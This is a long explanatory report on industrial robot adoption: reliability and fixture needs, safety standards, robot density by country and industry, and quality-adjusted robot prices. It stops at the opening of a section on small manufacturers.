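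Assembly robots must pick up loose parts and fit them together with little clearance. *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019) reviews a competition at the 2018 World Robot Summit, in which only one team's system completed the full three-dimensional assembly. That system was less versatile at the other tasks, which included gathering the parts into kits. Many teams mounted cameras beside their grippers, and one also printed its own fixtures from computer models of the parts. None had software that planned a multi-step assembly. According to the review, industrial assembly robots generally rely on custom-made jigs to position each part, much as the welding robots do.

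Tesla ran into these problems in 2018, when it tried to automate most of the production of its Model 3 electric car. The company had planned to build 5,000 cars a week but was building about 2,000. In April its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had relied too heavily on robots, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*. One robot was so bad at picking up fluffy fibreglass mats and laying them on battery packs that it held up production, and Tesla took it off the line. Tesla also removed what Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts".

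A month before Musk's admission, analysts at Sanford C. Bernstein had said Tesla was wrong to believe it could automate most of the work. Their lead author, Max Warburton, said that many companies had tried to automate final assembly and that it did not work, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. This warning is stronger evidence than Musk's explanation because it came before the event. Musk's account also doesn't separate the delay caused by robots from the delay caused by conveyors. Tesla did not give up on automation. Morris (2018), in *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*, noted that Tesla still called automation a pillar of its plan in a letter to shareholders, just before Musk and the finance chief told investors that using less of it would raise profit margins.

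### What a 99% success rate does to a production line

Suppose a robot took over the loading in the Volvo cell and placed each part correctly 99% of the time. Each cycle needs 13 parts, so the robot would fail 0.13 times per cycle on average. If each failure stopped the cell for five minutes while someone cleared the fault and placed the part by hand, the average cycle would lengthen from 212 seconds to 251. The cell would then complete about 106 cycles in a 7.4-hour shift instead of about 126, and it would stop about 14 times, or once every half hour.

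| Success rate per part | Stops per shift | Cycles completed per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43 | 65 |
| 99% | 14 | 106 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 123 |
| 99.99% | 0.16 | 125 |

At 99% reliability, the plant loses almost a sixth of its output and needs a worker nearby to restart the cell, and that worker could have loaded the parts instead. The robot becomes useful at around 99.9%. The length of each stoppage matters as much as how often the robot fails. If a restart took 30 seconds, the 99% robot would lose less than 2% of output.

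Breakdowns do more harm on long lines, because a stopped station soon leaves the next one without parts. A large car plant's body line has 400 to 600 robots, according to *Robotic Welding in Automotive Manufacturing* (2026), a guide by the equipment vendor EVSINT. Ayres and Miller gave 400 hours as the average time between failures for a robot in 1980. On a line of 500 such robots, one would break down every 48 minutes on average. Hunt and Hunt heard stories of workers literally cutting robots out of the line so that people could take over and keep production going.

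A robot that worked without fixtures would have to match the quality of robots that use them. EVSINT says the usual target is for 99.2% to 99.8% of vehicle bodies to leave a welding stage without needing rework. If each of five stages meets that target, between 96% and 99% of bodies need no rework at any stage. Robots reach these figures by repeating the same movements on parts that fixtures hold in place.

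### The robot's share of the cost

All this equipment and planning costs more than the robot. Respondents to the University of Michigan's Delphi survey in the early 1980s estimated that the robot made up 30% of a system's cost. Hunt and Hunt estimated from their own interviews that system integration made up about another 30%, which leaves about 40% for the remaining equipment. The survey respondents expected a robot to cost $30,000 in 1990, in 1980 dollars, so the complete system would have cost about $100,000 per robot.

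Recent figures are less solid. MfgRobots' *2026 Cobot Cost Guide* prices a collaborative arm at $25,000 to $60,000 and the installed system at $40,000 to $150,000. If the cheapest arms go into the cheapest systems and the most expensive arms into the most expensive systems, the arm makes up 40% to 63% of the cost. However, these are light arms that often do simple jobs with little guarding. For welding, painting or hazardous places, the total can exceed $200,000, according to the guide, and a $60,000 arm would then be less than 30% of it. The robot's share has probably risen since the 1980s for simple jobs, but there is no good evidence that it has risen for a welding cell like Volvo's.

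Much of the remaining cost is specific to one product. If fixtures and engineering come to $70,000, they add $70 to each part's cost in a run of 1,000 but only seven cents in a run of a million. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a common rule of thumb that people suit low volumes, robots medium volumes and single-purpose machines high volumes. It named the spot welding of cars, which robots do at high volume, as an exception. These costs are especially hard on small manufacturers, which have fewer parts to spread them over.

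### Keeping people away from fast arms

An arm that cannot sense its surroundings will also hit anyone who stands in its path. Interactive Training Systems' *Safety Devices* describes the protection around a Volvo cell with 23 robot controllers. A fence with six interlocked gates surrounds the robots. Where workers load parts, the machinery stops if light curtains, laser scanners or pressure-sensitive mats detect someone too close. Before entering for maintenance, each person puts a personal lock on the gate so nobody can restart the cell while a colleague is inside.

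The main international rules are in ISO 10218. Its first major revision since 2011 came out in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The new version requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also explicitly covers the whole robot cell and incorporates a formerly separate document on collaborative robots. Other changes listed by ANSI, the American standards institute, include cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that robots in one of two new classes can exert.

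The standard also sets how reliable each safety function must be. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, a protective stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain, must by default meet performance level d, the second highest of five. This means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A camera system that recognizes people 99% of the time is far too unreliable to replace a fence.

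The rules limit a robot to 250 mm per second in some situations, such as when someone teaches it from inside the fence. The Volvo plan typically gives a robot 1.5 seconds to move in and start welding, and at the reduced speed it would cover less than 40 cm in that time. Force-limited arms can work beside people, but making them safer also means making them slower. The part of the standard that covers robot cells also excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so complying with it does not clear a robot for use in shops or homes.

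### What vision and learned control can change

Commercial machine vision systems for factories existed by 1981, when Ayres and Miller described some that projected a pattern of light onto parts to locate them and guide an arm towards them. These systems worked when the lighting and the range of parts were controlled, so they reduced the need for a structured environment but did not remove it.

A camera is more useful when the robot can act on its images during a movement. If the camera has both the gripper and the part in view, the controller can keep reducing the gap between them, so an arm that is 2 mm off can still arrive in the right place. Control software trained on many examples can also choose a grip on a part that nobody has modelled, or respond when the part slips. This addresses what Ayres and Miller considered the basic limitation, the need to specify everything in advance.

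It is hard to establish how many robots now do paid work this way, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts a robot with learned control the same as one that replays taught positions in its totals. The IFR describes commercial use of humanoid robots as growing quickly and has started a separate survey of their makers. Such a survey can show how many robots are in use, but a factory deciding whether to buy one also needs to know its speed, its success rate and how often a person has to step in.

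The loading job in the Volvo cell illustrates the speed and reliability a robot would need. The worker picks up and places 13 parts in about 57 seconds, excluding walking, or a little over four seconds per part. A robot that took twice as long would add nearly a minute to a job that already overruns. A robot would also need a success rate of around 99.9%, unless it could recover from its mistakes.

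The ability to recover from failures may be the most valuable thing that learned control offers. If a robot still fails on 1% of parts but detects each failure and tries again, and the two attempts are independent, both fail on only one part in 10,000. The cell then stops about once every six shifts instead of 14 times per shift. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a part that is tangled or badly lit on the first attempt often still is on the second. If the second attempt fails on half of the parts that the first attempt failed on, the cell still stops seven or eight times per shift.

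Warehouses can tolerate more failures than a car-body assembly line. A robot picking goods from a bin can often leave a difficult item for a person and move on, which takes a few seconds and need not delay anyone else. Picking robots trained with machine learning should therefore be profitable in warehouses at success rates too low for loading a welding fixture.

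## Which industries and countries use the most robots

Carmakers and electronics manufacturers have bought about half of the industrial robots installed in recent years. Both make huge numbers of identical products, so they can spread the cost of fixtures and engineering over many units.

The work also suits machines. Without robots, car plant workers would have to move heavy welding guns and steel panels all day. Electronics parts are light, but assembly requires placing them precisely thousands of times per shift. Chip plants also use robots because people shed particles that can ruin silicon wafers.

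Both industries also have a lot of capital per worker, so an idle machine can cost more than the person who tends it. A $5 million machine that runs 6,000 hours a year for five years costs about $167 per hour of use. If a robot keeps it running for an extra half hour a day, 300 days a year, that time is worth $25,000 a year before any savings on wages.

Carmakers and electronics factories buy different kinds of robots. In 2004, according to UNECE, about 90% of the robots installed in the Americas were articulated robots, which are jointed arms like those that weld car bodies. In Asia, where electronics factories bought more, the share was 49%. Many of the other robots in Asia were simpler machines that slide along straight rails or swing in a flat plane, which is enough for placing small parts.

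Handling is the most common job for robots. In the federation's breakdown for 2022, nearly half of new robots were for handling, about a sixth for welding and about a tenth for assembly. Handling includes loading machines, moving parts and packing boxes, so almost every factory does some. Welding is largely confined to making cars and metal products.

### From cars to metal and food

The car industry used to buy a much larger share of new robots. In 2004 it bought 60% of new robots in Europe, including those bought by parts suppliers. The federation put the industry's worldwide share at about 43% in 2014, and that of electronics at about 21%. The car industry's share then fell to a low of 21% in 2020, according to Müller, before recovering slightly. Carmakers bought more robots in 2024 than in 2014, but other industries increased their purchases much faster.

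The next table shows world installations by industry. The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from Müller's counts, and those for 2025 are estimates.

| Industry | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Cars and car parts | 25% | 23% | 24–25% |
| Metal and machinery | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 4% | 5% | |
| Food and drink | 3% | 4% | |
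| All others | 11% | 14% | |
| Industry not known | 17% | 14% | |

The estimates for 2025 combine China's figures for that year, reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), with the 2024 figures for everywhere else. This is reasonable for the total, because installations outside China grew by only about 1% in 2025. The mix of industries outside China may have changed more, so it is unclear from the estimates whether cars or electronics ranked first. It is fairly safe to say that the metal industry's share rose, because the estimated increase is large.

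Metal and machinery companies installed almost 89,000 robots in 2024. Their annual installations had grown by 12% a year since 2019, compared with 8% in electronics and 5% in the car industry. That was an increase of about 38,000 robots a year over the five years, nearly as many as in electronics and more than in the car industry. The shift toward metal and machinery depends heavily on China, which received about three fifths of the industry's robots in 2024.

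Some of the recent change may come from better reporting. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of robots whose industry was unknown fell by about 21,000, while the number in metal and machinery rose by about 23,000. If suppliers had begun to name customers they used to leave out, every named industry would seem to grow. Better reporting cannot explain why the combined share of cars and electronics fell from 53% of all installations to 47%, because it could only have raised that share.

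In 2004, food companies bought just over 3% of new robots in Europe and less than 1% in America and Asia, or fewer than 2,000 in all. In 2024 they installed 20,792, more than ten times as many, while the whole market grew less than sixfold. Plastics and chemicals companies installed about 26,500. Demand in these industries can be volatile. Chinese food companies increased their installations by 86% in 2024 and then cut them by 37% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*).

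The American robot market still depends more on carmakers. They installed 13,500 of the country's roughly 38,000 new robots in 2025, or 36%, according to preliminary figures in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). The food industry bought 30% more robots than the year before, which brought it level with the electronics industry and the metal and machinery industry at about 3,000 each. Carmakers bought about 50% more robots than these three industries combined.

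### Car plants and the rest of manufacturing

In 2004 several countries had about one robot for every ten production workers in car making, according to UNECE. Few other factories came close.

| Country, 2004 | Robots per 10,000 car production workers | Robots per 10,000 employees, all manufacturing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | almost 1,600 | 123 | 13 |
| France | 1,030 | 78 | 13 |
| United States | 800 | 69 | 12 |
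| Spain | 870 | 81 | 11 |
| Germany | 1,140 | 162 | 7 |
| Sweden | 610 | 107 | 6 |
| Japan | almost 1,600 | 329 | 5 |

Japan's figures are too high because they still counted simpler machines as robots. The ratios for every country are also somewhat too high, because the car figures leave out office staff and engineers while the manufacturing figures include them. If a third of American car employees did not work in production, counting them would lower the industry's figure to about 533 robots per 10,000 employees and the ratio from 12 to 8.

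The figures for all manufacturing include car plants, however, so other factories had fewer robots per worker than those figures suggest. If carmakers employed one in twenty American manufacturing workers and had 800 robots per 10,000 of them, they would account for 40 of the country's 69 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The rest of manufacturing would then have about 31 robots per 10,000 workers.

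The gap has since narrowed. In 2021, according to the federation, the American car industry had 1,457 robots per 10,000 employees, about five times the 274 in American manufacturing as a whole. The ratio was just under four in Germany, which had 1,500 in its car industry and 397 overall, and in Japan, which had 1,422 and 399. South Korea had 2,867 in its car industry and 1,000 overall. Car plants in these countries, except possibly Japan's, kept adding robots, but other factories added them faster from a low base.

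### The countries with the most robots per worker

South Korea has the highest robot density and Singapore the second highest, both far ahead of all other countries, according to the International Federation of Robotics' November 2026 figures. The table combines those densities, as Interempresas reported them, with UNECE's densities for 2004 and the federation's installation counts. The last column comes from the federation's 2025 yearbook.

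| Country | Density, 2004 | Density, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world stock, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 144 | 1,066 | 30,000 | 8.4% |
| Singapore | | 873 | | |
| Germany | 162 | 469 | under 25,000 | 6.0% |
| Japan | 329 | 452 | 36,219 | 9.7% |
| United States | 69 | 323 | almost 38,500 | 8.4% |
| China | | 193 | 354,000 | 43.5% |
| World | | 152 | 603,000 | 100% |

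Sweden has the fifth most robotized industry of any country, and the United States is eighth, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). Denmark, Slovenia and the Netherlands are also in the top ten. Italy is not in the top ten, although it was ahead of Sweden in 2004 and had one of the most automated car industries in the world.

A country with few manufacturing workers can reach a high density with relatively few robots. Singapore's workforce is small enough that a handful of large electronics plants can change its rank. A plant with 1,000 robots adds 25 robots per 10,000 employees in a country with 400,000 factory workers, but less than two in Germany, which has about six million. Singapore's figures are also among the least stable. IFR's *Robot Race* ranked it first in the world in 2019, with 918 robots per 10,000 employees, but the growth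 rate that IFR published in April 2026 implies a revised figure of about 440 for that year.

Asia accounted for 74% of the robots installed in 2024, but its robot density in 2025 was 144, below the European Union's 240 and North America's 214, because it has so many factory workers. Asia's density rose by 47% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America.

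### South Korea

South Korea had fewer robots per worker than Germany in 2004, even though its count included simpler machines that Germany's count left out. It now has more than twice as many per worker as Germany. The International Federation of Robotics attributes this to South Korea's electronics and car industries, the two largest buyers of robots.

A country's mix of industries can make a large difference to its robot density. For example, two countries might both have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers in their car and electronics factories and 200 in their other factories. If cars and electronics employ 15% of factory workers in one country and 5% in the other, their overall densities are 395 and 265, even though similar factories are equally automated in both.

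However, this explains only part of South Korea's lead, because its car plants had almost twice as many robots per employee as Germany's in 2021. With the same mix of industries, Germany would probably still have a much lower density. The two countries may make different products within each industry, or Korean companies may automate more of the same work.

Large business groups are a likely reason for South Korea's high robot density. Hyundai makes most of the country's cars, while Samsung, SK and LG dominate electronics, and all of them have the long production runs and engineering staff that robots need. This explanation is hard to test because national figures do not separate large companies from small ones. The groups have also been buying robot makers. NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026) lists Samsung's growing stake in Rainbow Robotics, LG's takeover of Bear Robotics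 and Doosan Robotics' purchase of Onexia, an American automation company. These deals cannot explain the high density because they came after Korean factories had adopted robots.

South Korea's high robot density does not come from a strong robot industry of its own. The Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state research institute, ranked the country's makers of manufacturing robots last in competitiveness among six countries in 2025, behind those of Japan, Germany, the United States, Switzerland and China. Park Sang-soo, a researcher at the institute, recommended that policy go beyond spreading robots and use the experience of Korean factories to build up domestic technology and companies. The government has already made "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) a strategic field, but it is too early to see any effect in the robot counts.

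South Korea's yearly robot installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. The stock kept rising through 2024 because the robots that left the count under the 12-year rule dated from years when Korean factories bought far fewer, but that growth may soon end. Of the roughly 392,000 robots in the country at the end of 2024, about 186,000 were installed from 2019 to 2024 and the other 206,000 in the six years before, or about 34,000 a year. Those older robots will all leave the count by the end of 2030. If installations stay at 31,000 a year, the stock will fall to 372,000 by then, about 5% below its 2024 level.

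This may not happen, because the federation expects new investment by Korean carmakers to take effect in 2027 and 2028.

### Ageing and wages

South Korea, Germany and Japan all have ageing workforces, which could give them a reason to automate. Middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so their labour becomes more expensive when there are fewer of them.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested this idea in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They measured ageing as the actual and projected change, between 1990 and 2025, in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They compared this with the growth in robots per 1,000 workers in each country from 1993 to 2014. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with an additional increase of about 0.9 robots per 1,000 workers, while the average increase was about three. Differences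 in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries.

Countries that age quickly might use more robots only because they happen to have large car industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo had two further pieces of evidence. They predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which rules out the possibility that factory jobs changed the age structure by attracting migrants. They also found that areas of the United States that aged faster had more of the companies that install robots. This comparison is useful because the areas share national laws and much the same culture. Together these results make it fairly likely that ageing causes some automation.

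But the effect is too small to explain South Korea's position. Even if its ratio had risen by 50 percentage points more than Germany's, the estimate would predict only 45 more robots per 10,000 workers over the period studied, and South Korea now has about 600 more than Germany. Its workforce has also kept ageing since 2019, but robot sales there have not increased.

Wages affect the decision more directly. If a $100,000 cell replaces one worker who costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself in 20 months, leaving aside maintenance. If the worker costs $15,000, it takes almost seven years. Mexico fits this pattern. It has a large car industry but only 64 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

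*Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018), by Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, uses manufacturing pay to estimate how many robots each country should have. South Korea had more than twice its estimated number, and several other East Asian countries were also well above theirs. The United States had only about half of its estimated number.

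Atkinson attributed the Asian lead partly to government support for robots, but his comparison cannot separate the effect of policy from that of industry mix. A country that makes a lot of chips and cars will have more robots than its average wage predicts, whatever its government does. His method also depends on robot density figures for China that have since changed a great deal. The results for South Korea and the United States are more reliable and show that high wages alone do not lead to a high robot density.

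### Why Japan levelled off

Japan installed 37,086 robots in 2004 and 36,219 in 2025, while world installations rose more than sixfold. Japan's stock of robots grew by only 1.2% a year, from about 356,000 in 2004 to about 451,000 in 2024.

The stock shrank for the first time in 1998, the first sign of a plateau, and kept shrinking until 2003. Japan's change of definition explains part of this decline. From 2001, the count excluded new purchases of the simpler machines but still subtracted old ones as they wore out. This effect would have continued until about 2012, when the last of the counted machines reached the end of a 12-year life.

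But the change in definition cannot have started the decline, which began three years earlier. The decline also slowed in 2002 and 2003, after the change. The slump that followed Japan's boom was the more important cause. Japan still had uses for more robots. In 2004 its carmakers increased their installations by 42% and its electronics companies by 64%, and the stock began to grow again.

The flat sales since then are harder to explain. One possibility is saturation: factories may already have robots wherever robots are profitable. If robots last 12 years, Japan needs about 37,500 a year to keep a stock of 451,000 constant, almost exactly what it has bought in weak years such as 2025. This limit is not permanent, because it depends on what robots can do and what they cost. South Korea's car industry had twice as many robots per employee as Japan's in 2021, which suggests that Japanese carmakers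 could have used more.

Another possibility is that factories moved abroad. In 2005, UNECE expected Japanese carmakers to expand in the United States and raise robot sales there. Japanese carmakers now build about twice as many vehicles abroad as at home, and the robots in those plants count towards other countries' totals. A Japanese company can therefore keep automating even if Japan's robot market doesn't grow.

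Saturation keeps a country's robot stock and density steady, while relocation can lower both. Imagine a country with 10 million factory workers and 450,000 robots, a density of 450 robots per 10,000 workers. If its factories are saturated, both figures stay the same. If its carmakers instead move plants with 200,000 workers and 30,000 robots abroad, the stock falls to 420,000 and the density to 429. The density falls because those plants had more robots per worker than average.

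Japan's robot density rose from 329 to 446 between 2004 and 2024, so neither relocation nor saturation can be the full explanation. Factories that stayed in Japan must have added robots. The published densities imply that the manufacturing workforce shrank by about 7%, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. These national totals cannot show how many robots Japan would have if its carmakers had expanded at home. But Korean car plants use many more robots than Japanese ones, so relocation probably held back sales more than saturation did.

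The 19% fall in 2025 is weak evidence for either explanation, because robot sales often drop that much in a bad year. The federation expects Japanese demand to grow slightly but thinks a major recovery is unlikely in the short to medium term.

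## How robot prices fell once quality is taken into account

Robots became much cheaper during the 1990s, and they also got better. The simplest measure of price, sales revenue divided by the number of robots sold, does not account for improvements in quality. It also changes when buyers switch to smaller models. If half of the robots sold are small arms at $15,000 and half are large ones at $60,000, the average price is $37,500. If small arms then grow to three quarters of the robots sold, the average falls by 30% to $26,250, even though neither price has changed.

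A quality-adjusted price avoids this by tracking the cost of a robot whose performance stays the same. To calculate it, statisticians must put a value on each improvement, such as higher speed, and some of their choices are debatable.

### How the index works

One method is to follow the price of the same model from year to year. This misses part of the fall if manufacturers keep the prices of old models unchanged and offer better value in new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of the price of AI services, cites a producer price index that understated the fall in computer chip prices for this reason.

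Another method, hedonic regression, uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each trait. For robots, the equation might be

ln(price) = aₜ + b₁ ln(payload) + b₂ ln(speed) + b₃ ln(precision) + b₄ (number of axes)

If b₁ is 0.3, an arm that can carry 10% more costs about 3% more. The term aₜ takes a separate value each year and measures how the price changes when all the traits stay the same.

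Jurkat and colleagues describe the IFR's cruder method, which was based on production costs. Five multinational robot makers reported list prices each year for two clearly defined models, along with their technical characteristics. The IFR then estimated what the latest robot would have cost in earlier years. It assigned 20% of a robot's price to the control unit, 40% to mechanical parts that improve, such as arms and drives, and 40% to parts that do not, such as casings. For the control unit, it used the American producer price index for computers. For the improving parts, it assumed that cost rises in proportion to a weighted average of four traits, which did not include the number of axes.

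Take an older robot that costs $100,000 and a newer one that costs $60,000.

| Trait | Weight | Older robot | Newer robot | Improvement | Weighted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0.2 | 100 kg | 120 kg | 20% | 4% |
| Repeatability | 0.3 | 0.4 mm | 0.2 mm | 100% | 30% |
| Combined speed of six axes | 0.3 | 600° per second | 900° per second | 50% | 15% |
| Reach | 0.2 | 2.5 m | 2.75 m | 10% | 2% |

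The weighted improvements add up to 51%, so the improved parts would have cost $60,400 instead of $40,000 in the earlier year. The casings and other unchanged parts would still have cost $40,000. If, judging by computer prices, the newer control unit would have cost three times as much as the old one, it adds $60,000. The newer robot would therefore have cost $160,400 in the earlier year. Its actual price of $60,000 is 37% of that, compared with 60% of the older robot's price.

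The result depends heavily on the control unit. If the cost multiple based on computer prices had been five instead of three, the quality-adjusted price would have fallen to 30% instead of 37%. But the control unit also contains the electronics that power the robot's motors, and these electronics may not get cheaper as fast as computers do. How to measure repeatability is also a judgement, but counting a halved error as a 50% improvement instead of 100% would only raise the result from 37% to 39%.

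More fundamentally, the index measures what improvements cost to make, which may differ from what they are worth to a buyer. A factory that lifts 20 kg parts gains nothing from a robot that can carry 120 kg instead of 100. But the four traits also leave out reliability and ease of programming, which may matter more to a buyer than reach.

### A fall to one-fifth, or to 28%

According to *World survey reports boom in robot investment*, an average robot in 1999 cost one-fifth as much as an equivalent robot in 1990. This figure is for American buyers at each year's exchange rates, so changes in the value of the dollar affected it, because most robot makers were European or Japanese. The IFR also calculated an index with exchange rates fixed at their 1990 level, which is a better guide to the price of robots in general.

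| Year | List price, fixed exchange rates | Quality-adjusted price, fixed exchange rates | Quality-adjusted price in the United States, current exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 74 | 54 | 36 |
| 1996 | 66 | 41 | 40 |
| 1999 | 59 | 28 | 20 |
| 2001 | 57 | 27 | 15 |
| 2005 | 54 | 22 | 17 |

At fixed exchange rates, the quality-adjusted price fell to 28% of its 1990 level by 1999. It fell to between 24% and 33% in the five European countries for which the IFR calculated national figures, so a fivefold fall is at the high end.

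Robot prices fell even further relative to labour costs. American labour costs rose by 52% from 1990 to 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*. Relative to those costs, the price of a robot of constant quality in 2001 was about a sixth of its 1990 level.

At fixed exchange rates, the quality-adjusted price fell by 13% a year from 1990 to 1999 but by less than 4% a year from 2000 to 2005. UNECE attributed the slowdown to the spread of robots beyond the car industry, where customers wanted bespoke solutions. This explanation is not very convincing, because the index used list prices for standard models. Part of the slowdown may also come from a change of survey, since the IFR joined the results of one survey for 1990 to 1999 and another for 2001 to 2005. The IFR stopped producing the index after 2005 because of the effort involved and its confidentiality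 rules.

The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found in 2018 that robots had raised productivity and wages in rich countries, used the IFR's prices to argue that falling costs were a critical reason for adoption. Graetz and Michaels left prices out of their main statistical analysis because the index varied too little, according to *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022). The index has one figure per country per year, with no breakdown by industry, so researchers can't use it to separate the effect of cheaper robots from the effects of other changes in the same year.

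### Later evidence from Japan

The Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots also begins in 1990 but continues to the present. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) estimates changes in quality by comparing this index with average prices calculated from Japanese sales records. If the average price stays the same while the price of a constant-quality robot halves, the average robot must have become twice as good. The paper finds that annual quality growth was about three percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and most of its measures show quality falling in the later decade.

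Robot makers' products probably did not get worse. If buyers switched to smaller, simpler arms, the quality of the average robot would fall even if every model improved. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the Bank of Japan does not explain exactly how it adjusts for quality. In *Measuring robot quality*, a shorter article on the same work, they add that their method does not capture new uses made possible by better software. The finding is therefore only weak evidence of a slowdown in robot technology, and we can learn little from it about robots that rely on learned control.

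### What a robot costs now

The market value of a year's robot installations reached a record $16.7 billion, according to IFR's *Press Releases* of January 2026. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 per robot. The average American robot cost $112,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation since then.

Average robot prices vary widely between countries. Jurkat and colleagues calculated averages for 2019 of $53,000 in North America, $50,000 in Germany, $32,000 in China and $22,000 in South Korea. China's growing share of the market therefore lowers the world average even if prices in each country stay the same. South Korea's average fell from $44,000 in 1996 to $19,000 in 1997, then rose to $41,000 in 1998. Changes in the mix of robots or errors in the data are more likely explanations for this swing than changes in list prices. All these figures exclude the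 rest of the robot cell.

In China, the average robot price fell by 38% between 2007 and 2019, from $51,000 to $32,000, according to IFR estimates. Parts have continued to get cheaper. One Chinese maker of the precision gears used in robot joints cut its average price by 29% from 2023 to 2025, according to *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026), a report on the robot price war in the Chinese magazine 凤凰周刊.

However, several manufacturers raised the prices of industrial robots in 2026. Efort raised some prices by 5% to 12% in January, and Inovance followed in March with increases of 5% to 15%. Efort blamed the cost of materials, including memory chips, whose price had risen about 300% since the start of 2025. Estun, another large manufacturer, called the increases a price "repair" that would help drive out low-end producers, which suggests that earlier prices had been too low for some companies to make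 money.

The steepest recent price cuts are in humanoid robots. Unitree's average price per humanoid fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. This figure is not adjusted for quality, and some of the fall probably comes from smaller, simpler models. The cheapest two-legged robot sells for just under 10,000 yuan, but an industry adviser told 凤凰周刊 that the difference between such machines and industrial ones is basically the difference between toys and tools. Competition has also halved the cost of humanoid hands (Liao, 2026, *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*), but high-precision parts have been harder to make cheaply.

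### Why cheaper robots did not bring a surge in sales

Factories worldwide bought about 80,000 robots in both 1990 and 1999, although the quality-adjusted price fell by more than two thirds over that period. Sales look flat partly because the count, unlike the price, is not adjusted for quality. The IFR's two indices imply that a robot in 1999 was about 2.1 times as good as one in 1990, so the robots sold in 1999 were equivalent to about 170,000 robots of 1990 quality. Better robots can even reduce the number a factory needs, where one faster robot can do the work of two older ones.

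Adachi and colleagues used Japanese data from 1978 to 2017 to estimate how demand for robots responds to price. They relied on the fact that carmakers' welding robots became much cheaper, while the assembly robots that electronics companies mostly bought fell much less in price. Across 13 industries, a 1% lower price was associated with 1.54% more robots in use. Their estimates ranged from about 1.2% to 1.9%, depending on what else they controlled for.

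The next table applies the 1.54% estimate to three measures of American prices between 1990 and 2000.

| Price measure | Price in 2000 (1990 = 100) | Predicted growth in robots in use |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid, North America | 70 | 1.7 times |
| List price | 37 | 4.6 times |
| Quality-adjusted list price | 18 | 14 times |

The United States had about 37,000 robots around 1990, and North America had about 90,000 at the end of 2000, so the stock grew roughly 2.4 times. The first row is the proper comparison because Adachi and colleagues based their main estimate on average prices. Allowing for the rise in American wages would increase its prediction to about three times. Growth in North America was therefore about as large as the fall in average prices would predict, but far below the prediction from quality-adjusted prices. Average prices fell less than list prices, probably because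 buyers spent some of their savings on bigger or better robots.

Weak demand in Japan explains most of the rest of the puzzle. Welding robots kept getting cheaper, yet Japanese makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 48% less on robots from 1993 to 1997 than in the previous five years, and Japanese electronics companies spent 28% less. In the European Union and the United States, annual robot investment doubled between 1994 and 1999.

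A limited range of suitable tasks probably also held back sales. Adachi and colleagues assume in their model that robots cannot do some tasks at any price, so lower prices alone do not lead companies to use robots for new tasks. The history of assembly robots gives this assumption some support. Japanese electronics companies' spending on robots rose almost sevenfold between the five years to 1982 and the five years to 1992, although the price of their main type fell relatively little. New uses and a booming economy must have mattered more than price. The 1.54% estimate may therefore be too high for a price cut alone, since robots often became cheaper and more capable at the same time.

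There is less evidence that the cost of integration held back sales, though in principle it could have. List prices fell 41% from 1990 to 1999. If the arm accounts for $50,000 of a $150,000 cell, a cut of that size in its price reduces the total by only 14%. The arm's share would then drop from 33% to 23% if the other costs stayed the same. Yet the IFR still put the share at about a third in 2020, much the same as estimates from the early 1980s. Either the other costs fell about as fast as the price of the arm, or the IFR was repeating an old rule of thumb. Nobody seems to have published a price index for integration that could show which explanation is right.

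The world's robot stock grew faster after 2003, although prices were by then falling more slowly. Some of this faster growth may have been a delayed response to the price cuts of the 1990s, since factories often wait until they replace a production line to buy robots. But much of the later growth came from China, which had only about 7,000 robots in 2004.

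## Why large firms adopted robots and most small manufacturers did not

Robots became much cheaper, but most factories did not buy any. Around 2018, fewer than one in ten manufacturing plants in Germany had a robot, as did a similar share of American manufacturing companies. The IFR's counts do not show which companies own the robots, so economists use customs records and surveys of manufacturers instead.

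### How many manufacturers have robots

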